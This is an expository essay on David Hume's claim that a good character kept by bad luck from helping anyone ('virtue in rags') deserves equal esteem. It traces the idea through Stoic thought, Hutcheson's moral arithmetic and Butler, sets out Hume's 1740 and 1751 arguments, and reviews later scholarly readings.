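# Hume's "virtue in rags" and judging character by tendencies rather than outcomes

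## Merit and fortune before Hume

"Virtue in rags" is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's phrase for a good character that bad luck keeps from benefiting anyone. In *Of the other virtues and vices*, the closing part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume held that such a character is still virtuous and earns the same esteem as a luckier one. The claim belongs to an old dispute in ethics over whether people should be praised and blamed for their character or for what they bring about.

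Suppose two women are equally generous. Both notice when a neighbour is short of money, and both give without waiting for thanks. One lives in a town on a decent income and has kept several families fed over twenty years. A tyrant locked up the other when she was nineteen, and she has spent the same twenty years in a dungeon, with nobody to help and no means of helping. They differ only in their circumstances, which suggests that they have equal merit. But the first woman has fed several families and the second has helped nobody, and it would be odd if that difference counted for nothing.

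The women share a disposition, a lasting readiness to feel and act in a certain way, whether or not an occasion for it comes. Generosity also has a tendency, meaning the effects it usually has in ordinary circumstances: generous people mostly leave those around them better off. This is true of generosity as such, so it holds for the prisoner's generosity too, even though hers has never fed anyone. The outcome is what in fact followed in one case, and the two women's outcomes differ greatly. Hume and his friend Adam Smith used the word "fortune" for whatever affects an outcome but does not come from the person's character or intention. Here, both the tyrant and the other woman's decent income count as fortune.

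Fortune can spoil an attempt, as when the free woman sends money and a thief takes it on the road, or prevent any attempt, as when someone is held in a dungeon. Philosophers who write about moral luck now call the first resultant luck and the second circumstantial luck.

### The Stoics, Horace and Dryden

The Stoics, whose school Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held the most uncompromising view, that virtue is the only real good and lies wholly in the state of a person's mind. A person can therefore lose money, health or liberty through bad luck, but not virtue. In their view, an archer who has done everything possible to aim well has achieved what matters, even if a gust of wind carries the arrow wide.

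Hume's phrase probably derives from a related thought in poetry. In *Odes* 3.29, Horace pictures Fortune as a fickle woman with wings. When she shakes them to leave, the speaker returns her presents and wraps himself in his own virtue (*mea virtute me involvo*), which John Conington's 1882 translation renders as "Cloak me in native worth". He then takes Poverty as a bride without a dowry. The rags are John Dryden's addition, in his free English version of 1685, which has the line "Virtue, though in rags, will keep me warm" (line 87, according to Luminarium's page of quotations, *John Dryden*).

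Hume names no source, but the wording is close enough to make a debt to Dryden a good guess. Dryden's speaker is himself the man in rags, and he says he can do without Fortune because virtue keeps him warm. Hume's sentence is about what other people feel when they look at such a man. These claims are separate, since somebody could think that the prisoner's generosity gives her no comfort, and even makes the dungeon worse, and still think that she deserves as much praise as the woman in the town.

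### Hutcheson's calculation

Fifteen years before Hume published on the subject, Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who later taught at Glasgow, tried to do the comparison by arithmetic. Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725; the modern edition, by Wolfgang Leidhold, is from 2008), argued that human beings have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness. The title page of the first edition advertised an attempt to bring mathematical calculation into morals. The basic equation is

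M = B × A

where M is the "moment of good", the quantity of public good a person produces, B is the person's benevolence and A is the person's ability. Nobody can look into another person's heart and read off B. But a spectator can often see how much good somebody did and estimate how much that person was able to do, and dividing the one by the other gives

B = M / A

Hutcheson measured virtue by benevolence (B), which he calculated by dividing the good a person does (M) by their ability (A). Suppose ability means the greatest amount of good the person could have done. Someone with an ability of 100 who does 50 units of good scores 0.5. Someone with an ability of 2 who does 2 units scores 1, and is twice as virtuous by this measure despite doing a twenty-fifth of the good. Nobody can do more good than they are able to, so the score never exceeds 1, and virtue is perfect when M equals A. Hutcheson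 saw in this the only basis for the Stoics' boast that an innocent creature striving with its utmost power could equal the gods in virtue. A god of infinite ability would have to produce infinite good to score 1.

He also corrected for the part played by self-interest, I. If self-interest helped motivate the good action, the spectator subtracts it, so B = (M − I) / A. If it opposed the action, the spectator adds it, so B = (M + I) / A. For example, if 20 of the rich benefactor's 50 units came about only through the hope of a title, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If the same 50 units went against an interest worth 20, it rises to 0.7. An advantage that follows from the action but was not the person's aim changes nothing.

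Hutcheson concluded from this that "no external Circumstances of Fortune, no involuntary Disadvantages, can exclude any Mortal" from the highest heroism, which he thought the most joyful conclusion imaginable for people of the lowest rank. Someone who can do only a little good can still match anyone's ratio of good done to ability, provided their ability is proportionately small. An honest trader, a faithful adviser or a hospitable neighbour may therefore be as virtuous as a prince or a general. Hutcheson also held that an unsuccessful attempt at kindness is as amiable as a successful one if it came from equally strong benevolence, which covers the case of the thief on the road.

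The calculation fails for the prisoner in the dungeon. Her ability and the good she does are both zero, so her virtue comes out as 0/0, which is undefined rather than zero. Putting A = 0 into the first equation gives 0 = B × 0, which is true for every value of B, so a saint and a brute would satisfy it equally well. Shrinking the prisoner's ability towards zero does not help either. Someone who always does all the good she can scores 1 at any ability above zero, while someone who always does half of what she can scores 0.5. To choose between these scores, we would already have to know how virtuous the prisoner is, which is what the calculation was supposed to find out. The arithmetic thus supports Hutcheson's corollary for anyone with some ability, however slight, but gives no answer for someone whom fortune has left with none.

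Hutcheson's other remarks, though not his formula, suggest that he would have called the prisoner fully virtuous and said that the difficulty lay in measuring his virtue, which seems a sensible answer. He warned that the rule correcting for interest covers only the "external Marks" by which people must judge one another. Someone may have enough benevolence to overcome any difficulty and never meet one, and Hutcheson held that this person is as virtuous as if the proof had been given. He also thought gratitude to a benefactor amiable even where the grateful person can do nothing to benefit or hurt him. His example was devotion to God, towards whom everyone is in something like the prisoner's position. And he wanted spectators to judge a character by its "fix'd Disposition" rather than by passing fits of kindness or temper.

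Hutcheson's formulas were still in the third edition of 1729, but the corrected copies of the fourth, from 1738, leave them out. According to the preface, they had come to seem useless and were disagreeable to some readers. (The fourth edition had been printed before Hutcheson's corrections arrived, and the printer had to replace sheets, so uncorrected copies with the algebra also exist.) In the corrected text, virtue still varies directly with the good done and inversely with ability, but the relation is stated in words. The remark about fortune also remains, though it now refers to the virtue rather than to the quotient that expresses the degree of virtue.

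Hutcheson used the example of a farm to show why ability matters in the calculation. Nobody likes a barren, rocky farm more after hearing that it yields as much as it can. But everyone thinks better of a poor man after hearing that his small kindness was all he could do. Hutcheson argued that if approval were just pleasure at advantages received, people would rate actions by the size of the benefit and ignore who had been able to do more.

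### Butler's conditional

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, published Hume's thesis four years before Hume did. His short dissertation *Of the Nature of Virtue* (1736) defines character as the fixed and habitual principles from which people would act "if occasions and circumstances gave them power". By this definition, if a prisoner would feed the hungry if she could reach them, that is part of her character even while she is in the dungeon and can feed no one. Butler added that people think well or ill of characters without regard to how much good or evil those who have them are able to do.

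What somebody would have done is harder to check than what she did. Butler noticed that even visible good conduct shows less about a person's character than it appears to. In common cases a very weak regard for virtue is enough to make people act well, so a spectator cannot tell how strong the principle behind the act was. Similarly, the twenty years of giving by the woman in the town show that she is generous, but they do not show how generous she is if giving came easily on her income.

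Butler offered his point as an observation about how the human moral faculty works and did not try to derive it from anything more basic. Neither he nor Hutcheson had much reason to find the prisoner troubling, since both placed merit in the agent's own principles or affections, which a dungeon does not change. The prisoner was a much more awkward case for Hume because of where he thought approval comes from.

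### Approval, sympathy and the general point of view

Hume agreed with Hutcheson that moral approval is a feeling, a particular kind of pleasure that arises when someone contemplates a person's character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that this pleasure differs from the pleasures of good music and good wine, which also differ from each other. On this view, a spectator who feels this pleasure already feels that the character is virtuous, and does not infer the virtue from the pleasure.

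In Hume's theory, moral feeling is directed at a person's character. Actions matter only as signs of some durable quality of mind, and an action that comes from no constant principle has no influence on love or hatred, and so no place in morality. Hume thought actions were better signs of character than words or wishes. But "we are never to consider any single action" when tracing where morals come from, because a single action is over too soon to fix anyone's feelings about the person who did it. So far, the theory allows a prisoner to be virtuous even if he can't act on his virtue.

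In most cases, sympathy causes the feeling. Hume used the word for the process by which an idea of another person's feeling turns into that feeling in us, not for pity. When a woman sees a stranger smile, she forms an idea of the stranger's happiness, because experience has taught her what smiles go with. For Hume, an idea differs from a feeling only in being fainter. The woman also has a very vivid awareness of herself at every moment, and vividness spreads from one perception to others that resemble it, lie close to it or are its cause or effect. Because the stranger is a human being much like her, the idea of the stranger's happiness gains vividness from her sense of herself until it becomes the feeling itself, and she is a little happier. Hume compared people to strings wound to the same pitch, where the motion of one sets off the rest.

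The process can also begin from the causes of a feeling. Hume imagined himself present before a serious operation, watching the assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons. He would feel pity and terror even before the surgeon began.

In Hume's account, a spectator who considers someone's generosity thinks of the people it helps and shares their pleasure by sympathy. The generosity then becomes agreeable to the spectator as a means to that pleasure. Hume explained much of beauty in the same way. A fertile field or a well-planned house pleases a visitor who will never own it, because the visitor shares the owner's satisfaction. Approval of a character is therefore much more like pleasure in a useful object than Hutcheson had allowed.

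Hume's main evidence was justice. A single just act may do harm, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one, but people devised the rules of property for the good of society as a whole. People also approve of justice in remote countries and past ages, where they have nothing to gain from it. He argued that they must be pleased by the good of those societies, and that the good of strangers pleases only through sympathy. Sympathy with the effects of a quality is therefore enough to produce strong moral approval. Hume thought philosophers should not look for a second cause when they already have a sufficient one, so he extended the explanation to generosity, charity and clemency. The inference is reasonable but not compelling, because a follower of Hutcheson could accept the whole account of justice and still insist that benevolence pleases directly.

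For Hume, a quality may earn approval by being useful or immediately agreeable, either to others or to its possessor. Bad fortune can block some of these sources of approval more easily than others. A naturally cheerful temper can remain agreeable to its owner in prison, at least for a while, but generosity is chiefly useful to others and needs someone to receive it.

Hume himself raised an objection to basing morals on sympathy. People sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with countrymen than with foreigners. But their esteem does not vary in this way, since they give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". So it seems that esteem cannot come from sympathy.

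Hume replied that people correct for their position. Each person stands in a different relation to everyone else, and those relations keep changing, as when a stranger becomes an acquaintance. If people judged characters only from where they happened to stand, they would constantly contradict one another and their own earlier judgments. To be able to talk at all, they settle on "steady and general points of view", setting aside their own interest and distance, and consider how a character affects those who deal with its owner. People make a similar correction when judging what they see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful. In the same way, a diligent servant may arouse warmer feelings in his master than Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot, does in a history book. The master does not conclude that the servant is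 the better man, because he knows that Brutus, seen equally near, would move him far more.

The correction is often incomplete. Hume admitted that feelings can be stubborn and that people sometimes correct only their language, calling Brutus more admirable while still feeling more for the servant. Scholars disagree about what gives the corrected judgment its authority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the dispute, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord holds that the general point of view lets people avoid the practical conflicts that private viewpoints would cause, Rachel Cohon holds that judgments made from it are the most likely to be true, and Philip Reed denies that it is Hume's standard of virtue at all. If Sayre-McCord is right, people have good reason to agree in calling the prisoner virtuous. On Cohon's reading, they are also more likely to be right about her character.

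But the correction for distance cannot by itself explain why we approve of the virtuous prisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that sympathy conveys only feelings that people actually have, or that the spectator believes they have. A spectator who moves closer to Brutus in imagination can share the pleasure of the Romans he benefited, but one who moves closer to the prisoner finds nobody whom her generosity has pleased.

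## Hume's argument of 1740 that unlucky virtue is still virtue

Hume raised two objections to his own theory in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the last volume of the *Treatise* (1740). One was the problem of distance, and the other was virtue in rags. He discussed virtue in rags in five paragraphs (19 to 23 in the standard numbering), which contain two replies that are easy to mistake for one.

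### The objection

Hume starts from what he takes to be a fact about people. Their love for a virtuous man follows him "into a dungeon or desart", where he can no longer act on his virtue. This makes trouble for the sympathy theory:

1. People approve of a socially useful character because they sympathize with those who benefit from it.
2. A good end gives merit only to a means that actually brings it about.
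3. In the dungeon, nobody benefits.
4. So nobody should approve of the prisoner's character.
5. But people do approve of it.

Something in the list has to go, and a critic of Hume would say that it is the claim about sympathy.

Hume could easily have explained the prisoner's merit by sympathy with the prisoner herself, but he did not. On his theory, a quality can also earn approval by being agreeable to its possessor, and kind feelings are often pleasant. But this explanation would give her the wrong sort of merit, because spectators would esteem her as they esteem a cheerful person. If longing to help people made the dungeon worse for her, her generosity would count against her.

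He did not deny that people approve of the prisoner either, and he had some evidence that they do. Earlier in the same volume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he had argued that people who praise an action are really praising the motive behind it, which they cannot see directly. Similarly, when someone fails to do what we expected of him, we blame him because we suppose that he lacked the proper motive. If we then find that the motive was strong in him but that circumstances unknown to us kept him from acting, Hume observed, we take back the blame and esteem him as much as if he had acted.

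If a woman promised to sit with a dying friend and never came, the family might call her heartless. Most families would apologize if they learned the next day that she had set out at once and been stranded overnight by a flood, and few would say that she was still a slightly worse friend than one who had arrived. Hume himself gives the opposite case, in which people blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection.

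This is good evidence that people care about motives, though it comes from easier cases than the dungeon. The stranded woman missed one visit, and her friends can judge her by years of other conduct. The evidence also doesn't explain why a good motive should please anyone when it achieves nothing. Hutcheson's answer was that benevolence pleases directly, but Hume could no longer give that answer and needed another.

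### The house no one will live in

Hume replies in paragraph 20 that a means can please us without achieving its end. A house "contriv'd with great judgment" for comfort pleases us even if we know that nobody will ever live in it. The fertile soil and mild climate of an empty country delight us when we think how happy they would make anyone who lived there. A man with a strong, active build is handsome even if he is in prison for life. In each case the object is fully suited to its end, and only external circumstances prevent it from achieving that end.

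The objection uses "complete" in two senses. An empty house is complete as a house, although it is not a complete cause of comfort because nobody is there to be comfortable. A house with no roof is different, because it would disappoint a tenant if one came. Similarly, the prisoner's generosity is complete as generosity. Someone who means well but never notices that other people are in need is more like the roofless house, because such a person would be little use to them in or out of prison.

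Hume explains this pleasure by saying that the imagination has feelings of its own, which respond to ideas too faint to count as beliefs and do not require their objects to exist. When a character is in every respect fit to benefit society, a spectator's imagination passes easily from the cause to its usual effect, without considering that some of the circumstances needed to produce it are missing. The spectator thinks of the generosity, then of people made happy by it, and is pleased. Hume attributes this to "general rules", which he says always influence the imagination and sometimes the judgment.

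Hume had described general rules in the first volume, in *Of unphilosophical probability*, as habits of expectation. Someone who has often seen one thing follow another will, on seeing the first, expect the second before having time to reflect. The habit is strongest when the new case exactly repeats the old ones, but it also works, more weakly, on similar cases. Hume's example is a man used to eating pears and peaches who will make do with melons.

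Habits of this kind can mislead us because a cause usually comes mixed with circumstances that do nothing to produce the effect. If those circumstances are numerous, striking and often present, they can bring the effect to mind even when the real cause is absent. Hume's example is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. He knows that the iron will hold him, but he trembles anyway because experience has led him to associate great depths with falling. His fear makes the idea of falling more vivid, which makes him more afraid.

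In *Hume's "General Rules"*, Chamberlain takes a general rule to be a very simple belief that arises too fast for a person's other beliefs to affect it. He compares Hume's account to modern dual-process theories, which divide thinking into quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. On his reading, only a sentence without words like "all" or "most", such as "fires cause heat", can express a general rule. The rule behind our approval of the prisoner is that benevolence causes pleasure.

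Hume's account of careful reasoning about probability shows what such a rule leaves out. Someone who has seen nineteen ships in twenty come home weighs the cases and concludes that the next ship will probably return. A spectator who weighed the prisoner's chances of making anyone happy with the same care would conclude that she has none. The spectator may well know this, but has already thought of happy people, and the calculation does not remove that thought.

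This still leaves the question of how a spectator moves from imagining happy people to sharing their pleasure, since Hume's usual examples of sympathy involve somebody who really has the feeling, such as the stranger who smiles. Chamberlain (2022), in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, answers it with what Hume called "delicate sympathy", the pleasure a spectator takes in anything that tends to please its possessor. Chamberlain calls the idea behind this pleasure a "quasi-belief". In the prisoner's case, the spectator shares the pleasure of people who do not exist, because the idea of them is vivid enough to cause a feeling even though the spectator would disown it if asked.

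That stretches the notion of sympathy a good deal, but one of Hume's examples makes it easier to accept. Critics of his day had noticed that sentences which are hard to pronounce seem ugly even when read silently. Hume explained that the reader imagines hearing them and shares the discomfort a speaker would feel. The reader dislikes the style even though no speaker actually feels that discomfort. Hume compared this directly to a good quality that accident has made powerless.

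### Separating fortune from disposition

The imagination can explain why the prisoner gets some approval, but not yet why she should get as much as the generous woman in the town. Hume admits in paragraph 21 that the feelings are unequal. When good fortune makes a good disposition actually beneficial, the spectator feels a stronger pleasure and a livelier sympathy. "We are more affected by it", he writes, but we do not say that it is more virtuous.

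His reason is that a change of fortune can make any benevolent disposition powerless. Because we know this, we separate the fortune from the disposition as far as we can. Suppose a tyrant locks up the woman in the town tomorrow. Her generosity will be the same, but its effects will stop. If her merit depended on those effects, she would become a worse person overnight without having changed. This would make no sense to Hume, because he thought that moral judgment is about character, and her imprisonment is not a sign of anything in her mind.

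Hume thus uses general rules to explain a feeling and the separation of fortune from disposition to explain a judgment. In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe gives a more unified account, in which a spectator who takes up the general point of view relies on general rules about a trait's regular effects. This neat reading does not fit paragraph 20 very well, because the imagination there responds before the spectator has taken up any point of view. Hume introduces deliberate correction only in paragraph 21, where he compares it to the correction for distance.

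The comparison helps up to a point, but correcting for distance changes only where the spectator imagines standing. To share in the good that the prisoner's generosity would do, the spectator has to imagine the facts of the prisoner's life changed, so that she is free, among people who need help, and has something to give them. Hume does not say which facts may be changed or how many, and the same question arises for his later version of the argument, about a peach tree.

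Hume claims only that the correction is enough to regulate "our abstract notions", and that people rely on it alone when they make general judgments about degrees of virtue. The passions do not always follow it, so he can accept that the woman in the town will get warmer thanks and more visitors. Adam Smith later gave much more weight to these uncorrected feelings.

Chamberlain thinks that the two halves of the reply cannot both be right. On his reading of general rules, any thought of a typically beneficial trait automatically produces approval, whose strength depends only on how much happiness people associate with traits of that type. If so, a spectator already approves equally of both women, and there is no difference in moral feeling to correct. Yet Hume writes of correcting "different sentiments of virtue". Chamberlain resolves this by arguing that only other feelings, such as love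 and gratitude, vary. He finds this view in Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he takes the common point of view to be the practice of voicing one's calm moral approval without the other feelings. He is unsure whether Hume already meant this in the *Treatise*.

A less drastic repair would treat the automatic approval as a minimum that sympathy with actual people can increase. Suppose a spectator who thinks about either woman imagines the people whom generosity usually helps, and feels 3 units of pleasure. Sympathy with the real families in the town adds another 4 for the free woman. The spectator then feels 7 for the free woman and 3 for the prisoner, and has to discount the extra 4 to call them equally virtuous. Both paragraphs are true on this reading. It requires giving up Chamberlain's claim that the strength of approval depends only on the type of trait,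 but that claim goes beyond what Hume says about the house or the prisoner.

Ordinary experience partly supports Chamberlain. He cites William Davie's observation that people do not seem to correct their first moral feelings. Few of us catch ourselves thinking less of a generous prisoner and then correcting that judgment. If Hume's correction happens, it must usually be so habitual that nobody notices it.

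### The tottering building

Hume says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that human generosity is limited, and in paragraph 23 he tries to reconcile this with his claim that sympathy extends to strangers and even to imaginary beneficiaries. He says that a house may displease me because its design is inconvenient for its owner, yet I may still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Feelings can influence taste without going beyond the imagination, but they must "touch the heart" to control what people do.

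Hume illustrates the difference with a building that looks clumsy and about to fall. It is ugly even to someone who is sure it is solid. The dislike is a kind of fear, but it feels different from the fear of standing under a wall one really thinks unsafe. Hume concludes that the "seeming tendencies" of objects cause feelings that are similar in kind to those caused by real consequences, but feel different. They differ enough that a person can have opposite feelings about the same thing at once. For example, a general besieging an enemy city can find its fortifications beautiful because they are strong and still want them destroyed.

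This explains how a spectator who fully knows the prisoner's situation can still approve of her. The spectator can be sorry that her generosity does no good and still admire it. It also shows that the admiration may have little practical effect, since someone can sincerely esteem her and do nothing to free her.

Chamberlain traces the difference in feeling to how detailed the spectator's ideas are. Detailed ideas of particular things cause violent passions, and general ideas cause calm ones. In Hume's example, the citizens of ancient Athens voted down a plan knowing only that it would greatly benefit them and that it was unjust. Hume thought the benefit tempted them less because they had no particular idea of what it was. In the same way, a spectator thinking of the prisoner imagines only "people whom generosity helps", while the families in the town have names and faces. That would explain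 why the free woman arouses more warmth.

The tottering building is a worse example than the fortifications because its appearance is misleading. It looks likely to fall, but it is solid and has no tendency to do so. The fortifications really do tend to keep armies out, and the prisoner's generosity really is of a kind that tends to help people. If we judged character by appearance, as we judge the building, a cold man with a warm manner would deserve the approval of everyone he charmed. Hume cannot have wanted that, since he had described the unlucky person's character as beneficial in its "natural tendency". He needs to contrast real tendencies with actual outcomes, and the phrase "seeming tendencies" obscures that contrast.

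### Whether the approval rests on a mistake

Hume himself criticizes general rules in the *Treatise*, where he introduces them as an "unphilosophical" kind of probability and as the source of prejudice. His example is the English opinion that an Irishman cannot have wit and a Frenchman cannot have solidity. He says people hold to this opinion even when the Irishman they are talking to is clearly very good company. The same mechanism produces approval of the prisoner, because a familiar type brings its usual effect to mind and the facts of the particular case make no difference.

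Chamberlain gathers other cases from the *Treatise* that cast doubt on our approval of the prisoner. We esteem a rich man because wealth usually makes people happy, even if he is too bad-tempered to enjoy his money. We are embarrassed for a fool who is not embarrassed himself. These reactions look like mistakes, or at least like feelings that a sensible person would not take very seriously. If we come to approve of the prisoner in the same way, perhaps a sensible person should not take that approval seriously either.

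Hume did think people could correct their general rules with other general rules. These are the rules of good causal reasoning, which we use to distinguish the circumstances that produce an effect from those that merely accompany it. When we review a hasty inference using these rules, we find it irregular and reject it. Hume thought that the vulgar usually follow their first impulse and the wise follow the correction. It amused him that general rules both cause the error and correct it. Hickerson (2013), in *What the Wise Ought Believe*, argues that being wise must be to some degree voluntary for Hume, since reflection is part of what separates the wise from the vulgar. So a wise spectator can at least decide to reconsider his first judgment of the prisoner.

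A second look would not obviously change the verdict. The man in the cage has an idea that he will fall, and the iron bars are evidence against it. The prejudiced Englishman believes that the Irishman is dull, and the conversation is evidence against that. But the spectator never believed that the prisoner was helping anyone. He believes that she is generous and that generosity usually does good, and her being alone in a dungeon is no evidence against either belief. Thinking a prisoner generous because she has the same accent as some generous people one used to know would be closer to prejudice.

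The rules of causal reasoning give Hume's argument some support. A spectator who compares generous and mean people living in similar freedom will find that the generous ones do more good, so their generosity must be part of the cause. A dungeon prevents a generous person from doing that good, but it is not part of her character. The spectator can therefore separate her disposition from her fortune, as Hume recommends.

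Causal reasoning cannot settle the whole matter, though, because someone can hold that merit should depend on the good a person actually does without being confused about causes. Such a critic can agree that generosity usually helps people but has not done so here, and conclude that the prisoner has less merit. The example of the empty house does not answer this critic, because the habit that makes the house pleasing would work just as well for the bad-tempered rich man. Hume has to rely instead on his claims that moral judgment is about character and that people need a standard which does not shift with every accident. I take these claims to be the real defence of virtue in rags, and I think the psychology of paragraph 20 is there to show that sympathy can supply the feeling.

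A more practical danger is that the rule may be false. Suppose people in some town believe that harsh parents generally raise happy children. They will approve of harshness even in a man who is in prison and has no children. If he were free, his neighbours might see how his temper affected a family and reconsider. While he is in prison, he gives them no reason to, so a mistaken rule is least likely to be corrected when the trait it concerns has no effects.

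### Usual effects as a shared standard

Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argued that many philosophers have misread Hume's impartial spectator as an "Ideal Observer", an imaginary judge who knows every effect of a person's character on everyone and responds without bias, and that this would be a worse theory than Hume's. Nobody can occupy the Ideal Observer's position, but people can consider how a certain kind of character usually affects its owner and those who deal with her, and they have some hope of agreeing about it.

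One child whom the woman in the town fed during her twenty years of giving may have become a doctor and another a thief, and each went on to affect hundreds of other people. Her neighbours will never agree on the total effect of her giving, but they can agree fairly quickly that it is good to have generous people around.

Sayre-McCord considered the reply that people need not be Ideal Observers, because they could each estimate how one would respond. He conceded that this might be enough to resolve their conflicts but thought it unlikely, because people who disagree about the actual effects of someone's character will carry that disagreement into their estimates. Simon Blackburn suggested a compromise to him, in which the Ideal Observer responds to the consequences of a type of character. Sayre-McCord noted that this would depart significantly from the standard theories, which use all the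 actual consequences of the individual's character. It would also bring the Ideal Observer much closer to Hume, who wrote in 1751 that only "the tendencies of actions and characters" count in our general moral judgments.

This argument has an odd weakness as a defence of the prisoner, because it is very easy to know that her generosity has no actual effects. If we went by usual effects only because actual effects are hard to trace, we would have no reason to do so in her case. Her character is hard to know, since she has hardly any opportunity to act, but Hume simply supposes that we know she is benevolent and asks what we would feel.

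The better argument is that a standard has to be the same for everyone. A judge who goes by actual effects when he can see them, and by usual effects when he cannot, will rank the two women differently once he learns that one of them is in prison. He will then disagree with a colleague who has not heard the news. People adopt a general point of view to avoid this kind of disagreement, so they have a good practical reason to judge everyone by usual effects. Whether this reason also shows that the prisoner deserves equal esteem depends on whether desert is anything more than what such a standard assigns. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume would probably say that it is not.

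Ben-Moshe doubts that Hume's standard is as steady as this suggests. Hume tells the spectator to sympathize with the "narrow circle" of people around the person judged. Drawing on earlier critics, Ben-Moshe points out that someone may show different sides to different people in the circle, that one trait may please some of them and hurt others, and that its members may be biased. Spectators also stand at different distances from the circle and so will sympathize with it unequally, which brings back the problem of distance.

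His remedy, which he models partly on Hume's essay about good judges of art, has two stages. Spectators first sympathize with people in several of the circles in which the person being judged moves. They then compare their impressions and reason together. Their aim is full and unbiased knowledge of how the person's traits affect the interests and pleasures of everyone in all those circles. No actual group has such knowledge, but people can get closer to it by talking.

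This would be an improvement for the woman in the town. It would not help the prisoner if "effects" meant the actual effects of her traits, since full knowledge of her circles would confirm that she has helped no one. Ben-Moshe's standard can accommodate virtue in rags only if the spectators want to know what a trait regularly does, and his own account of Hume's general rules suggests that they do. On that reading, his proposal fits well with Sayre-McCord's. People judge by usual effects and pool their experience to learn what those are, so the town that admires harsh parents would have to listen to their children.

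### Whether the virtue has to last

This assumes that the prisoner has a lasting virtuous disposition. Hume wrote that virtue depends on "durable principles of the mind", which most scholars take to be character traits. Chamberlain (2026), in *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and “Durable Principles of the Mind”*, argues that these principles are much briefer than character traits, and that a virtue can be a single passing desire.

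Chamberlain starts from Hume's theory that a mind is only a bundle of perceptions (feelings, sensations and ideas) that follow one another very quickly. Hume also held that a power is nothing apart from its exercise. Building on work by Hsueh Qu, Chamberlain infers that a trait such as generosity can only be a series of generous desires, with nothing called generosity continuing through the gaps between them.

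A durable principle, on this reading, is the series of connected perceptions around one action. Chamberlain's example is a stranger who gives a homeless man £20. An observer who saw her worried expression can infer that she noticed the man, felt sad for him, wanted to help and was glad afterwards. The sequence may last a few minutes, so it is durable only compared with the action. It connects the action to her mind, so that the observer's pleasure at the gift becomes approval of her, without the observer having to think that she is generous in general.

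Several passages in Hume support Chamberlain. Hume defined virtue in the *Enquiry* as any "mental action or quality" that gives a spectator the feeling of approval, and Chamberlain argues that a mental action must be a perception. When Hume looked for the vice in a wilful murder, he listed passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but not traits. Chamberlain adds that people sometimes act out of character, and that others praise and blame them for it.

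There is also evidence on the other side. Hume said that people get less blame for what they do in haste, because a hasty temper works only at intervals and does not infect the whole character. Chamberlain explains this by the regret that usually follows, which an observer approves of and sets against the offence. That may be right, but Hume mentions the whole character and not the regret. Shortly after the virtue-in-rags passage, Hume also wrote that indolence does not deprive a man of his abilities but "only suspends their exercise". If an ability consisted in its exercise, it is hard to see how indolence could suspend the exercise without removing the ability.

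Most of Hume's argument still holds if Chamberlain is right. General rules apply to types, and a single benevolent desire belongs to a type that usually does good. If the prisoner spends an afternoon wishing she could feed the hungry, a spectator who knows of it will think of people being fed and approve of her. Chamberlain reads the passage this way. On his reading, virtue in rags is even easier to have, because one sincere wish is enough. A selfish man who has such a wish on his first night in the dungeon has a virtue for as long as the wish lasts.

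Chamberlain's reading makes it harder to separate fortune from disposition. Hume argued that prison would leave the generous woman's disposition unchanged and take away only its effects. But if her disposition consists of generous desires, prison may take those away too, because people mostly want to help when they meet someone in need. After some years alone she might stop having such desires, although they would return within an hour of her release. By Butler's definition of character, and on the usual reading of Hume, she has been generous the whole time. On Chamberlain's reading, bad luck stopped her from being generous for part of that time.

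## Which circumstances fix a tendency, from 1751 to now

In a footnote to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume briefly repeated his 1740 reply about unlucky virtue. People feel more for someone whose virtue is useful, he argued, but they give the same praise to someone whose virtue goes no further than good intentions. He now wrote that general judgments depend on the tendencies of characters and "not their real accidental consequences", and that separating the character from the fortune takes only "an easy and necessary effort of thought".

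Hume's example this time was a peach tree. People call one peach tree better than another because it bears more or better fruit, and he thought they would praise it just as highly if snails had eaten the peaches before they ripened. Borrowing from the Gospels, he asked, "In morals too, is not the tree known by the fruit?" He assumed that anyone can tell nature from accident in a person as easily as in a tree.

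Hume's peach tree fits the case of the thief on the road better than that of the dungeon, because the tree bore fruit and then lost it. The prisoner is more like a peach tree in the north of Scotland that has never ripened a peach. A visitor from Provence may say nothing is wrong with the tree, while a local gardener may call it a poor tree because a good one would stand the cold. They can agree about everything the tree has done and would do if moved to France, but still disagree about whether the climate is an accident or something a good tree ought to cope with, and the words "nature" and "accident" do not settle that.

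Every claim about a tendency leaves room for this disagreement, because a disposition has its usual effects only within some range of situations, its reference circumstances. Hume never stated which range he meant. In 1740 he hardly needed to, because the spectator's approval rested on a habit formed by whatever the spectator had seen.

By 1751 Hume trusted such habits less. Some philosophers traced all moral approval to self-interest, and said that we admire ancient heroes by imagining what they would have done for us. Hume replied that nobody can conceive how a real feeling could come from a "known imaginary interest". He returned to the fear of heights, but now observed that custom soon cures it, and that people make moral judgments far too often for such an illusion to last. He was attacking imagined benefits to oneself, whereas the prisoner's would have gone to strangers. But a spectator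 knows that those benefits are imaginary too, so the argument is awkward for his earlier explanation. In the footnote he relies on judgment instead, and whoever judges must decide which circumstances to count.

### Why the tree is not virtuous

Hume argued in another note that a good peach tree is not virtuous, even though it is useful and people approve of what is useful. A useful person arouses a feeling mixed with affection and esteem, while a useful object arouses a much weaker feeling of a different kind. In his view, human nature makes thinking, rational beings the only proper objects of many passions. For example, nobody falls in love with a statue, even if its colour and shape are as fine as a living person's. People do speak of the "virtues" of herbs and minerals, but Hume attributed this to the caprice of language.

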